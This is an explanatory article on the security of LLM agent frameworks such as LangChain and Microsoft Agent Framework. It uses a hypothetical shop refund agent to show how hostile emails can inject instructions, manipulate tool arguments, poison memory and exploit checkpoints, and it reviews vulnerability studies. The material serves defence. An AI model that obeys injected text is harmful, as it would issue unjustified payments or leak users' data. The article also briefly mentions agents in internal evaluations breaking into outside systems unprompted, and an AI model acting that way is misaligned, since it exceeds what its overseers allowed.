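# The security of LLM agent frameworks: what is known and what can be relied on

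## What an agent framework does and where attacks enter

A large language model takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot look up an order, send an email or retain yesterday's conversation. An agent-building framework is a software library that adds these abilities. It connects the model to ordinary program functions, runs the functions the model selects, returns the results to the model and keeps a record of the exchange. Developers use frameworks to build agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses each next action after receiving the result of the last one. Harrison Chase released LangChain, an early and widely used framework, in October 2022. Others include LangGraph (from the same company), CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

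Security depends on what an attacker can make such a program do. A chatbot that can only write text can at worst write something bad in response to a stranger's message. If it can also pay out money, the message could cause a payment.

### The loop and the parts around it

LangChain's *Agents*, an introductory guide, describes an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop until it produces a final answer or reaches an iteration limit. A tool is a function that the program runs when the model outputs a call to it. According to LangChain's reference page *create_agent*, the program puts the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, at the head of a list of messages and sends the list to the model. If the reply contains tool calls, the program runs them, appends the results to the list and calls the model again. A reply without tool calls ends the loop. OpenAI's *Running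 agents* describes nearly the same cycle but adds a handoff, in which the model passes the task to a specialist agent and the loop continues.

The model itself never runs anything. It writes a request, and ordinary program code does the rest. This orchestration code has several jobs:

- Prompt assembly builds the text that the model will read. According to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), a typical agent combines user prompts, earlier conversation, tool calls and tool results.
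- Output parsing turns the model's reply into a function name and arguments, and tool dispatch calls that function. Some tools live on separate servers, which agents can find and call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard.
- Memory carries information forward. LangChain's library has a "checkpointer" for the state of a single conversation and a "store" for data that several conversations or users share.
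- Checkpoints are saved copies of the agent's state. In LangGraph, as LangChain documents it, the program files them under a conversation identifier and can later resume from one, replay the steps that followed it, or save an edited version.

Microsoft lists much the same parts for its own framework, along with middleware, meaning code that intercepts the agent's actions on their way through.

### One request from start to finish

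Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle its support inbox. The agent reads incoming email, queries the order database and saves checkpoints, and it can issue refunds. A customer writes that a 35-dollar kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number.

The program opens a new conversation record and builds a message list from the system prompt, which contains the shop's refund rules, and the email. The model's first reply contains a call to the order-lookup tool, with the order number as its argument. The parsing code extracts the tool name and argument, the dispatch code runs the query, and the program adds the database row (one kettle, 35 dollars, delivered Tuesday) to the list. It then sends the whole list to the model again. The second reply contains a call to refund 35 dollars, and the third contains a call to send a confirmation email. The fourth contains no tool call, so the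 run ends.

That makes four model calls and three tool runs. In LangGraph's documentation, a two-step program produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one holding the input and one after each step. By the same count, the seven steps in the kettle example leave nine checkpoints, unless the developer has chosen to save only when the run finishes.

### Why text can act as an instruction

By the fourth call, the list contains text from the shop's developer, the customer, the database and the model's earlier replies. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the basic operation as F(p ‖ d), where the program appends the outside data d to the developer's prompt p and the model F processes the result. Nothing in this operation prevents d from containing its own instructions.

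Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent as a user, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Injection through the shop's inbox is indirect because the email arrives as material for the agent to work on, while the system prompt sets the task.

Web developers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL, the language of database queries. A careless site pasted whatever a visitor typed into the text of a query, so a visitor could type database commands. The fix was the parameterized query, in which the program sets the query's structure before adding the visitor's input, so the database cannot read the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to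 LLMs because natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a SQL parser tell code from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that it leads experienced security people to expect an equally complete fix. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The two works disagree about the resemblance to SQL injection, but they agree that the dependable safeguards have to sit outside the model.

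Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data inside the prompt, using delimiters, role labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer the source of a text largely from its style and much less from its role label, which may be one reason. Microsoft, which makes an agent framework, also tells developers that the model cannot distinguish an instruction they wrote from one that arrived inside data.

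This evidence concerns existing models and does not rule out a future model that keeps the two apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that relies on the model.

Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data, the shop's agent would still need to act on some instructions in the data, such as a customer's "Please refund my kettle." A model that ignored every instruction in an email would be safe from hostile email, but it could not handle customer requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about agents that learn to use a service from its documentation. Somebody has to decide which instructions in the data carry authority, and for which actions.

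### What a hostile email can reach

Now suppose the email comes from someone who has bought nothing and has written it to look like a notice from the shop's management saying a refund is due.

An attack can first affect which action the model chooses. With the email in its input, the model may output a call to the refund tool without looking up any order. The program has not malfunctioned, since the reply parses correctly, the tool exists, the arguments have the right types, and the dispatch code runs as written.

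Attackers can influence a tool's arguments even when the model picks the right tool. An email might contain no instructions and only state that the kettle cost 350 dollars, and the model might copy that figure into the refund request. This is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that separating instructions from data would not be enough. The problem is worse if the lookup tool pastes its argument straight into a database query, because the attacker then only needs the model to copy database code from the email into the argument. Security people call this an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, meaning a flaw in conventional code that can be exploited only through a language model. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent projects and found that the most common root cause was model output passed into a tool's arguments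 without proper filtering.

Hostile text can also persist in stored state. The program saves the email, the model's replies and the tool results in the conversation's record. If a member of staff reopens the case next week, the hostile text goes to the model again. If the agent also keeps notes on customers in a store that all its conversations share, the text can reach cases unrelated to the sender. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A prompt injection in a document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

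Checkpoints add two risks. Replaying a LangGraph run from a checkpoint executes the later steps again, including calls to outside services. An engineer who replays the suspicious case to investigate it could therefore pay the refund twice, unless the payment code rejects duplicates. Loading a checkpoint also rebuilds program objects from saved data, and if the framework does this carelessly, the data can cause code to run, a flaw known as unsafe deserialization.

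### The layer that failed

The cause of an unjustified refund can lie in the model, in the framework's orchestration code, or in the application that the shop's developer built on the framework, and the fix depends on which.

If the model mistook a stranger's notice for a genuine one, its maker can train a more resistant model, which makes the mistake less likely. If the framework rebuilt a checkpoint unsafely, its maintainers can publish a corrected version, which removes the flaw from every application that installs it. If the developer gave the refund tool no upper limit, neither fix helps, because the framework ran the tool exactly as the developer defined it. Microsoft's documentation also separates what its framework handles from what it leaves to the developer. It names four trust boundaries, points where data crosses between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust: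 the AI service, the chat-history storage, the services that supply context, and whatever the tools connect to. The framework does not manage authentication, encryption or connection details for any of them.

People disagree about who is responsible for security flaws in agent frameworks. According to Shen and colleagues, when researchers reported that a LlamaIndex component for turning questions into database queries could delete data, the framework's maintainers replied that developers who use the feature must understand its risks. A developer of Langflow, another tool for building agents, said the administrator who runs the software was responsible for a code-execution flaw. Both positions are defensible, but an administrator who hasn't heard about these discussions can still end up with an exposed server.

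These disputes affect the public record, which uses three abbreviations. A CVE number identifies one published vulnerability, such as CVE-2024-23751 for the LlamaIndex case. A CWE number identifies a type of weakness, such as CWE-94 for code injection. CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but does not measure how often it is attacked. Shen and colleagues found 58 CWE types in their collection, some overlapping and some plainly wrong. For example, CVE-2024-23752 was labeled as missing authorization when it was code injection. They reclassified everything by hand. The LlamaIndex maintainers also said that SQL flaws in their project generally do not qualify for a CVE, so a missing entry can reflect a policy as easily as sound code.

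### Two attackers

Shen and colleagues assume two kinds of attacker, and the difference matters for almost every claim about an agent's safety.

The hostile user deals with the agent openly. This person can do anything the service lets the public do, send input in any format, call undocumented entry points, and pay for the model calls an attack needs. The hostile user doesn't know the server's internals, though the agent's replies may reveal some of them. At the shop, this might be a customer with a real order who writes thirty versions of a complaint and watches which ones get money. If the shop also put the agent behind a chat window, the same person could type there, and the injection would be direct. Repeated attempts leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

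An outsider can attack an agent without ever contacting it, by controlling or altering something the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or even the model service. For example, an honest customer with a genuine complaint might forward a courier's damage report as an attachment, unaware that it contains the attacker's text. Checking the sender's identity would not reveal the attack, and the customer may be the person harmed.

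Neither attacker starts with access to the shop's server. Someone who can already write to the checkpoint database is in a stronger position than either, and a defence that stops attacks sent by email may not stop that person.

### Tests and security properties

A security property is a statement of what an attacker with stated abilities cannot make a system do. An example is "No email can trigger a refund above 50 dollars", where the attacker can send any email. In contrast, "The agent resisted our tests" describes only how the agent handled the emails that the testers thought to write.

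Suppose the developers send 1,000 hostile emails and none of them yields a refund. If such emails worked 0.3 percent of the time, the test would still come back clean about one time in twenty, since 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is roughly 0.05. At that same rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one refund. This calculation favours the developers because it assumes that attackers write the way the testers did, while real attackers study the defence and change their text. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, so an email that failed once in testing may succeed later.

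The 50-dollar property needs another kind of argument. The developer adds a check to the payment code that refuses any amount above 50 dollars. The argument no longer depends on the email's wording, because the check applies whatever the model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term reference monitor for a component that permits or rejects each action according to a fixed policy. Microsoft (2026) describes the same split for its own framework, where the model chooses which actions to attempt and the program's rules determine which are allowed.

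Such a check also works when there is no attacker. A cap on refunds, for example, blocks refunds above the limit whether the model was manipulated, made a mistake or misbehaved on its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outsider directing them.

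It does so only if every route to the money passes through the check. A second tool that issues store credit would bypass it. A flaw in the framework that let an email run code on the server would also bypass it, since the attacker could then contact the payment provider directly. The refund property therefore depends on the orchestration code as well as the developer's few lines of code.

The wording of the property also matters, because ten refunds of 49 dollars each satisfy it, and so does a 49-dollar refund to someone who never ordered anything. The shop probably wants limits per order and per day, and an amount taken from the order database, never from the email.

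## What framework makers promise and what they switch on by default

The shop's developer wrote the check that limited refunds to 50 dollars. A framework can also supply protection, but how far a developer can rely on it depends on whether it is a documented feature, a safe default or a tested guarantee. A documented feature is available for the developer to use, such as a prompt that asks a member of staff to approve a refund before it goes out. A safe default is already on, so the prompt would appear for every refund until the developer turned it off. A tested guarantee would be a security property that the maker states for a released version and backs with tests by attackers who know how the defence works. LangChain and Microsoft document many features and some safe defaults. Neither offers a tested guarantee in its security documentation, though one experimental Microsoft feature comes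 fairly close.

Microsoft's main framework is now Agent Framework, which merges two older libraries, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, and reached version 1.0 on 2 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Both older libraries are in maintenance mode, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* (2026). That usually means fixes but no new features, so teams still running AutoGen can't count on getting the protections described below. CrewAI, Google and OpenAI set their own terms and defaults, which can't be inferred from other companies' choices.

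### What counts as a flaw

LangChain takes reports of security flaws through a disclosure programme that opened on the reporting platform Intigriti on 30 July 2026. It promises to validate critical reports within two working days. The programme covers flaws in a project's default behaviour and in common configurations, leaked credentials, and attacks on the way LangChain builds and releases software. It accepts prompt injection only when the injection is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's own code, because frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs".

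Under this rule, LangChain would want a report if the text of an email to the shop got framework code to run the attacker's program, but it would have nothing to fix if the same email only led the model to refund a kettle that nobody bought.

The programme also excludes flaws in the developer's own code, in deprecated functions, and in templates and example projects, which developers often copy. It excludes flaws that appear only under non-default settings too, which fits awkwardly with LangChain's interest in commonly used configurations, since a common setting may not be the default. Some repositories contain a threat model listing the risks that LangChain has already accepted, and developers would benefit from reading it before choosing a framework. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure*, a company-wide policy, also rules out issues that affect only its users and involve no vulnerability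 under LangChain's control.

LangChain pays nothing for vulnerability reports, although its security policy still calls the programme a "bug bounty". In 2024 it offered bounties for LangGraph and several other packages, but excluded its ready-made tools and a package of experimental code. It warned that it would mark reports on the experimental code as "interesting or waste of time". Such exclusions can affect which flaws people look for, and therefore which ones appear in public vulnerability records.

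Microsoft's safety guidance similarly describes security as a shared responsibility, in which the framework supplies the building blocks and the developer validates inputs, secures data flows and configures tools. Developers should treat model-written arguments as untrusted, just as they would treat user input on a website. Only system messages deserve full trust, and the developer has to keep outside text out of them. A shop breaks this rule if it inserts each customer's name into the system prompt to make the agent friendlier.

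| Question | LangChain and LangGraph | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does a tool call wait for a person? | Not in the basic loop | Not by default, except for the harness's built-in file tools |
| Can the model run code it has written? | Only through tools the developer adds; LangChain suggests a container | Only if the developer adds shell tools or a code-running tool |
| What happens when a checkpoint contains an unfamiliar type of object? | LangGraph logs a warning and loads it | File and Cosmos DB storage refuse to load it |
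| What must the developer supply? | Narrow permissions, sandboxing, layered defences | Input checks, approval settings, secure storage, authentication, length and rate limits |

### Approval before a tool runs

In the basic LangChain loop, the program runs whatever tool calls the model outputs. Microsoft's agents do the same unless the developer marks a tool as requiring approval. According to Microsoft, when the model calls a marked tool, the run ends early and returns a request for approval instead of a final answer. The calling program has to show the request to someone and start a new run with that person's decision.

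If this works as documented, a marked tool runs only after a person approves it. The refund requested in the hostile email would wait for a member of staff to approve it, however cleverly the email was worded. It would still go through if that person believed the email.

Microsoft recommends requiring approval for tools that change data, spend money, send messages or do anything hard to undo. This would include the shop's refund tool and its confirmation email. But some of Microsoft's code samples set approval to "never", so an agent copied from them runs tools without approval unless the developer changes the setting. In a comment, Microsoft explains that this keeps the sample short and that production code should always require approval.

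Microsoft also promotes a fuller agent, which it calls a harness, with planning, memory and other features already connected. When it released the harness in July, Microsoft (2026) listed tool approval among the features that are on by default. This feature remembers and automates approval decisions, but the developer's own tools still pause for approval only if the developer marks them (Microsoft, *Agent Harness*, 2026). The built-in file tools are stricter. Every call needs approval, even a read, and the tools can reach only one folder. File access is opt-in and triggers a warning when a developer enables it.

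The harness also turns on web search, where the model service provides it, and file memory that persists across turns. So by default, a harness agent can read web pages written by strangers and save notes about them. It can also run a refund tool without asking for approval, unless the tool is marked as requiring it. These defaults are ill-suited to anyone worried about indirect injection.

Microsoft says that constant approval prompts become tedious and make the risky ones harder to notice. Users of the harness can therefore approve a tool for the rest of a session, either with any arguments or only with exactly the same ones. Developers can also write rules that approve some calls without asking the user. Microsoft's example approves any trade worth less than 1,000 dollars. Like the shop's 50-dollar limit, this rule applies to each call separately, so a series of smaller trades would pass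 even if their total exceeded the limit.

The harness stores these standing approvals in the session record, which users can export and reload. Microsoft separately tells developers to treat a session from an untrusted source as untrusted input. That advice seems worth following, because an altered session file might already contain approvals.

LangChain may come to rely even more heavily on human approval. John Kennedy's draft threat model for Deep Agents, another LangChain library, lists it as the primary security control. If the final version keeps this, much of the protection will depend on developers leaving approval prompts switched on and on people reading them.

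### Code the model writes

Unlike a tool that can only issue refunds, a tool that runs code can do anything its environment allows, so the developer has to restrict that environment.

Microsoft leaves shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, out of its default agents. Microsoft's *Agent Harness in Agent Framework* (2026) describes two options for developers who add them. A local shell runs commands on the host machine, and a hosted shell runs them in a managed environment elsewhere. If the host machine also holds payment credentials, commands run in a local shell could expose them.

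Microsoft's more careful option is CodeAct, in which the model writes one short program that runs in a sandbox, instead of making a chain of separate tool calls. Developers can limit the files and network addresses that the program can reach. If the sandbox works, code influenced by a hostile email can't read the server's passwords or contact the payment provider directly. But developers can also let the program call tools from inside the sandbox, and if the refund tool is one of them, those limits don't restrict refunds.

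CodeAct also changes how approval works, because one decision covers the whole program. A member of staff could approve a script that issues five refunds without being asked about each one. Microsoft advises direct tool calls where each action needs its own approval. Developers may be tempted to ignore this advice, because Microsoft says CodeAct can roughly halve waiting times on tasks that use many tools. The sandbox comes in a separate pre-release package, so a developer who installs only the core framework doesn't have it.

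In its security policy, LangChain suggests running the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a restricted view of the machine. An agent in a well-configured container can delete only the files that the developer put within its reach. LangChain says no single technique is perfect, so it recommends combining the container with read-only permissions. The advice is sound, but developers have to set up the container themselves.

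### Guardrails and allowlists

A guardrail is a check on the text going into a model or coming out of it. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others use a second model to judge the text. At the shop, an input guardrail might reject emails that look like forged notices from management, and an output guardrail might stop a reply that contains a card number.

A guardrail blocks what its check recognises, so it works well for exact conditions, such as a refund above 50 dollars. It works less well for "suspicious email", because the attacker can rewrite the email until it no longer looks suspicious. Microsoft similarly calls filtering hostile text "lossy" and says it needs retuning as attackers adapt. Microsoft also says that warnings in the prompt make known attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule out new ones.

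An allowlist is a list of what a program may do, and everything else is blocked. The simplest kind is a list of tools. If the refund tool isn't on it, no email can get the agent to call that tool. This is a strong protection, but it doesn't help with the tools the agent needs for its job, because those have to be on the list.

Allowlists can also apply to a tool's arguments. Microsoft advises checking that a file path is inside a permitted folder, because a search for suspicious patterns may miss a harmful path. LangChain recommends limiting credentials just as narrowly and tells developers to assume that a model will use any permission it has. If the shop's order-lookup account can delete records, the developer should expect the model to delete some eventually. If the account can only read the orders table, an email that inserts database code into the lookup could still expose orders but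 could not delete them.

### Saved state and development servers

LangChain warns that an attacker who can write to a LangGraph checkpoint database may be able to run code when the program loads the data. A strict mode restricts loading to a list of safe types, but the developer has to switch it on. Otherwise, as LangChain documents, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type and loads it anyway. According to *PYSEC-2026-2573*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, all the checkpoint storage that ships with LangGraph uses the affected component by default, so a developer can be exposed without changing any settings.

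Microsoft, by contrast, had made both its file storage and its Cosmos DB storage reject checkpoints containing any type outside a built-in list by April 2026. In March it was still warning that a malicious checkpoint could execute arbitrary code. Developers whose checkpoints contain their own types have to name those types, and Microsoft marked the Cosmos DB change as "breaking", meaning it could stop existing programs from working.

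The list is a safe default, but Microsoft doesn't present it as a guarantee. The company tells developers to secure the storage themselves. In documentation proposed in June, Microsoft (2026) called the filter an extra layer and "not a security boundary".

Development servers, which let a programmer try out an agent in a browser, raise a similar issue. Microsoft describes its own, DevUI, as a sample application that is not for production. By default, DevUI accepts connections only from the programmer's own machine, which is safe as long as that setting is unchanged. Token login is optional, and the standard mode includes tools for debugging, reloading and deployment. Someone who opens DevUI to the network, for example to show a colleague, also needs to add the login and switch to the restricted mode.

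### The nearest thing to a guarantee

Microsoft makes its strongest claim about FIDES, a feature it calls deterministic because the decision to block a tool doesn't depend on the model's judgement. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for how confidential the content is. When data from several sources is combined, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. Before a tool runs, FIDES compares the labels with what the tool accepts.

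Suppose the shop labels incoming email as untrusted and sets the refund tool to refuse untrusted material. If the model reads the hostile email directly and then calls the refund tool, FIDES blocks the call. It also blocks the refund for the cracked kettle, because that request came by email too. Microsoft acknowledges that its labels can be too conservative in this way. The developer can have FIDES ask a person instead of blocking the call, but then the protection again depends on what that person decides.

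The guarantee also depends on labels that developers can forget to add. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature in May, said that FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now says that such a tool's output is treated as untrusted and public by default, so a developer should check what the installed version does. The newer default, which Microsoft describes as secure, guards against prompt injection in the tool's output but doesn't keep that output confidential. If the developer forgets to label a tool that returns customers' addresses, FIDES will treat the addresses as public, and its confidentiality check won't stop another tool from publishing them.

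FIDES is opt-in, experimental and available only in Python. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa and colleagues, presents a formal model of the approach and evaluates a research version on AgentDojo, a benchmark that attacks agents with prompt injection. The results support the design, but the evaluation did not cover the feature Microsoft ships.

### Who should carry the risk

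Makers of general-purpose frameworks argue that they can't know which actions will be legitimate in a given application. A 350-dollar refund is probably fraud at a kettle shop but routine at a furniture store. Microsoft says it sets no limits on text length or request rates because the framework "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". A default that suits one developer can also break another's program. If approval prompts were on by default, an agent that processes invoices overnight would stop at the first one and wait until morning.

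LangGraph's maintainers also argue, in an advisory that GitLab reproduces in its database, that anyone who can write to the checkpoint store has usually caused a serious incident already. They add that they knew of no exploitation in practice. This is a reasonable argument about the flaw's urgency. But they acknowledge in the same advisory that the flaw can let someone with write access execute code and expose cloud credentials, which could make the incident much worse.

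The usual reply is that defaults decide what most users get, since many developers never read the security documentation and some just copy a sample. Safer defaults don't require makers to know which actions are legitimate. A framework could ask for approval before running any tool until the developer marks that tool as safe. The developer, who knows what the tool does, would then have to decide before anything went wrong.

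Framework makers already set limits without knowing what an application is for. InfoQ describes a test by a Microsoft architect in which Agent Framework stopped its own loop after 40 round trips. GitHub's Copilot SDK, another Microsoft product, reached 300 without stopping itself when the tester had switched off the outside controls. A limit of 40 may be wrong for some agents, but developers can change it, and it keeps an agent stuck in a loop from continuing to spend money.

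So the makers' argument is strong for refunds, because no library can check whether a refund is appropriate. It is weak for checkpoints, because deciding which types of object belong in one is a much smaller problem, and the developer can list any that are missing. LangChain and Microsoft both had to choose a default for checkpoints, with about the same knowledge of their users' programs, and only Microsoft chose the strict setting.

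Stricter defaults break programs on upgrade, and people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them. In April, Microsoft accepted the breakage for checkpoints, but it hasn't accepted the extra prompts for ordinary tools, which still run without user approval.

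## What public vulnerability records show

Vulnerability records describe cases where someone found that a program did not behave as documented. They usually name the affected package, the vulnerable versions, the type of weakness and the fixed version, if there is one. Some have a CVE number, while others exist only as security advisories (public notices about a flaw) or bug reports.

The kettle shop's developer can learn from a single record that the installed version of a framework is unsafe. Researchers have also studied hundreds of these records to find out what usually goes wrong in LLM software and how much of it involves the model.

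### Mostly familiar weaknesses

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database and found 295 entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" or "mcp". The most common labels were code injection, in which an attacker's text runs as program code (24), unsafe deserialization (22) and command injection, in which the text runs as an operating-system command (22). All three long predate language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness at the level of code.

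That finding partly reflects the method, because whoever files an advisory picks a label from the existing CWE catalogue, and a new kind of flaw would probably get the closest existing label. Still, two of the researchers read 100 advisories closely and found nothing that led them to propose a new class.

For the close reading, the two readers labelled advisories using a list of ten risks in LLM applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. An advisory could get several labels. The readers worked separately at first and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They labelled 44 advisories "supply chain", for risks from components made by someone else, 20 "excessive agency", for models with more power than they should have, and 18 "prompt injection". The supply-chain label is loose, since almost any flaw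 in a library that other people install could qualify.

Seven advisories described a combination of prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency. An attack that uses a hostile email to make an agent issue an unwanted refund would follow roughly the same steps. The coding mistake that the attacker finally exploits is an old kind, but reaching it through prompt injection is new.

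Selecting by keyword also picks up irrelevant records. Shifat and colleagues found that 33 of the 133 packages in their 295 advisories had no essential connection to LLMs. Those packages accounted for 35 advisories, which the researchers left out of the close reading, but the counts of 24, 22 and 22 still include them. The search can also miss a flaw in an agent library if the advisory contains none of the keywords.

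Shen and colleagues studied the 50 agent projects with the most stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, a mix of frameworks such as LangChain and finished applications. They collected every vulnerability they could find in the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and their public bug reports, 221 in total. The bug reports matter because developers sometimes fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number.

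Code injection was again the most common type, with 48 cases. There were 39 cases of path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder, and 35 of faulty login or permission checks. The mean CVSS severity score was 7.89 out of 10 overall and 9.24 for code injection. About three quarters of the flaws were rated high or critical.

The user interface had 95 flaws, more than any other location, and they closely resembled flaws in ordinary web applications. Another 68 were in tools. A developer who worried only about hostile emails would therefore miss much of the known risk, because a hostile user who finds an unprotected entry point on the shop's server may be able to attack it without going through the model.

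### How often the model takes part

Estimates of how many vulnerabilities depend on a model vary widely. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) set out to separate LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities from others. Their definition covers cases where the model writes code or a database query that the program then runs, chooses a tool or its arguments, or produces output that the program displays or parses unsafely.

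One study began with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. A search of three public databases found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in those components. Five security researchers reviewed them by hand, tracing how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable operation, and classified 41 as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. In 20 of these, the program runs code or an expression that the model wrote.

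That is 1.4 percent of the records. Ma and colleagues report a lower share for an earlier dataset, from *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), where 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities required a model.

Shen and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite. In 52 of their 221 cases, model output went into a tool's arguments without proper filtering. In another seven, the code that parses the model's reply mishandled particular outputs, and in three, a browser ran a harmful script that the model had written. These 62 cases make up 28 percent of the total.

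| Dataset | What it samples | Vulnerabilities | Need model output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* | Libraries that LLM applications depend on | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | 230 components listed on huntr | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 50 popular agent projects | 221 | 62 | 28% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team sampled. The dependency dataset covers 3,373 components and includes vulnerabilities from as far back as 2008. Judging by their names, some of the applications with the most vulnerable dependencies do face swapping or background removal. Triggering a flaw in an image library almost never requires a language model, even if many LLM applications install the library. Huntr's list is also broad and includes general deep-learning and computing frameworks. Shen and colleagues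 chose only agent projects, which typically give a model tools to run.

Results differ between samples. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and placed 50.3 percent in the application layer and 42.7 percent in the model layer. Agent developers would mostly be concerned with the application layer.

Ma and colleagues found 41 cases in 230 components, while Shen and colleagues found 62 in 50 projects. Ma's sample included more ordinary software, which explains the lower percentage but can't explain the lower total. The lists differ, although both include LangChain and LlamaIndex, and at least two differences in method probably lowered Ma's count.

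Ma and colleagues used only vulnerability databases, whereas Shen and colleagues also read bug reports. This difference probably affects LLM-in-the-loop flaws more than others. For example, LlamaIndex's maintainers consider SQL flaws generally ineligible for a CVE, so a flaw that lets the model write a destructive query might appear only in a bug report. Ma and colleagues also left out any case without enough evidence that a model was necessary, which makes each of their 41 cases more trustworthy but means the total is a minimum.

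The share also depends on the definition. Shen and colleagues' headline figure is higher than 28 percent because they count 82 flaws (37.1 percent) as "agent-specific". The extra 20 involve prompts, model settings or the documents an agent loads as background knowledge. One was in a LangChain component that reads a website's list of pages. A hostile list could make the component fetch pages from a company's internal network. This flaw is not an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, because no model had to write anything for the attack to work.

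Ma and colleagues draw a boundary that is harder to follow. They call 75 further records "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in LLM software that a model does not trigger, and the remaining 2,772 "unrelated to LLMs". Yet all 2,888 records came from components on a list of AI software, and their examples of ecosystem flaws include a path traversal in a chat interface and a slow text-matching routine in a model library. Many of the 2,772 could be flaws of the same kind. The paper doesn't give a rule that clearly separates the two groups.

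This choice largely determines the percentage. The 41 are 35 percent of the 116 records that Ma and colleagues kept, which is close to Shen's figure. All 116 have an official fix, which the team needed for a later experiment. In Shen's sample, 62 of the 221 flaws had no fix. If Ma and colleagues kept only fixed flaws, they may have dropped some LLM-in-the-loop cases just because those had no fix.

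Shen's 28 percent is the more useful estimate for someone building on an agent framework, because it comes from software of the same kind. The 1.4 percent mainly reflects how much ordinary code surrounds the models. Both figures are shares of reported flaws and don't measure how often attackers exploit those flaws, so neither gives the probability that the next attack on the shop will go through its model.

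### Severity and a missing field

Ma and colleagues also report that LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities are unusually severe, with 51.2 percent rated critical, but the comparisons in the paper's abstract and body differ. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5 percent higher than for LLM-ecosystem flaws and 30.3 percent higher than for conventional ones. In the body, the differences are 28.8 and 35.1 percent. The 15.5 figure appears in the body as a gap in how often automated tools repaired the flaws, so it may have been copied into the abstract's severity comparison by mistake.

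Even the larger gap may reflect the type of flaw rather than the involvement of a model. About half of the 41 let an attacker run code, and such flaws get high severity scores with or without a model. In Shen's sample, code injection averaged 9.24, while cross-site scripting, which runs a script in a visitor's browser, averaged 6.73. A fair test would compare code injection through a model with code injection without one.

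Researchers have to read GitHub's advisories by hand because the advisories have no field for whether a flaw involves a model. Shifat and colleagues point out that an advisory lists the package, versions, severity and CWE label. A flaw in spacy-llm, a library that adds language models to text-processing programs, was labeled code injection, which is correct but omits that the attack works through a prompt template.

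If the shop's developer receives a code-injection alert, the label alone won't show whether a stranger's email could trigger the flaw or the attacker would need access to an administration page. Those cases call for different emergency measures. A yes-or-no field would help if the people who fill it in agreed on what counts. The dispute over 1.4 and 28 percent suggests they would need a written definition first.

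### Fixes that did not hold

Shen and colleagues also tracked how developers responded to each of the 221 flaws. Developers took some protective measure within 60 days in 133 cases and took longer in 26. The median time to act was 11 days. They took no measure in the other 62 cases, where 52 reports got no response or a rejection and ten got a reply but no change.

Eleven days is quick, but 43 of the 159 measures left the flaw exploitable, and another 12 protected only users who configured the software correctly. That leaves 104 flaws, or 47 percent of the original 221, that an attacker could no longer exploit under any settings.

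In 17 of the 43 failures, developers had only published a warning or moved the risky code into a package marked experimental. In 24, they had added a filter that attackers could get around. Filters were by far the most common measure overall, used for 93 flaws, probably because a developer can add one without redesigning anything.

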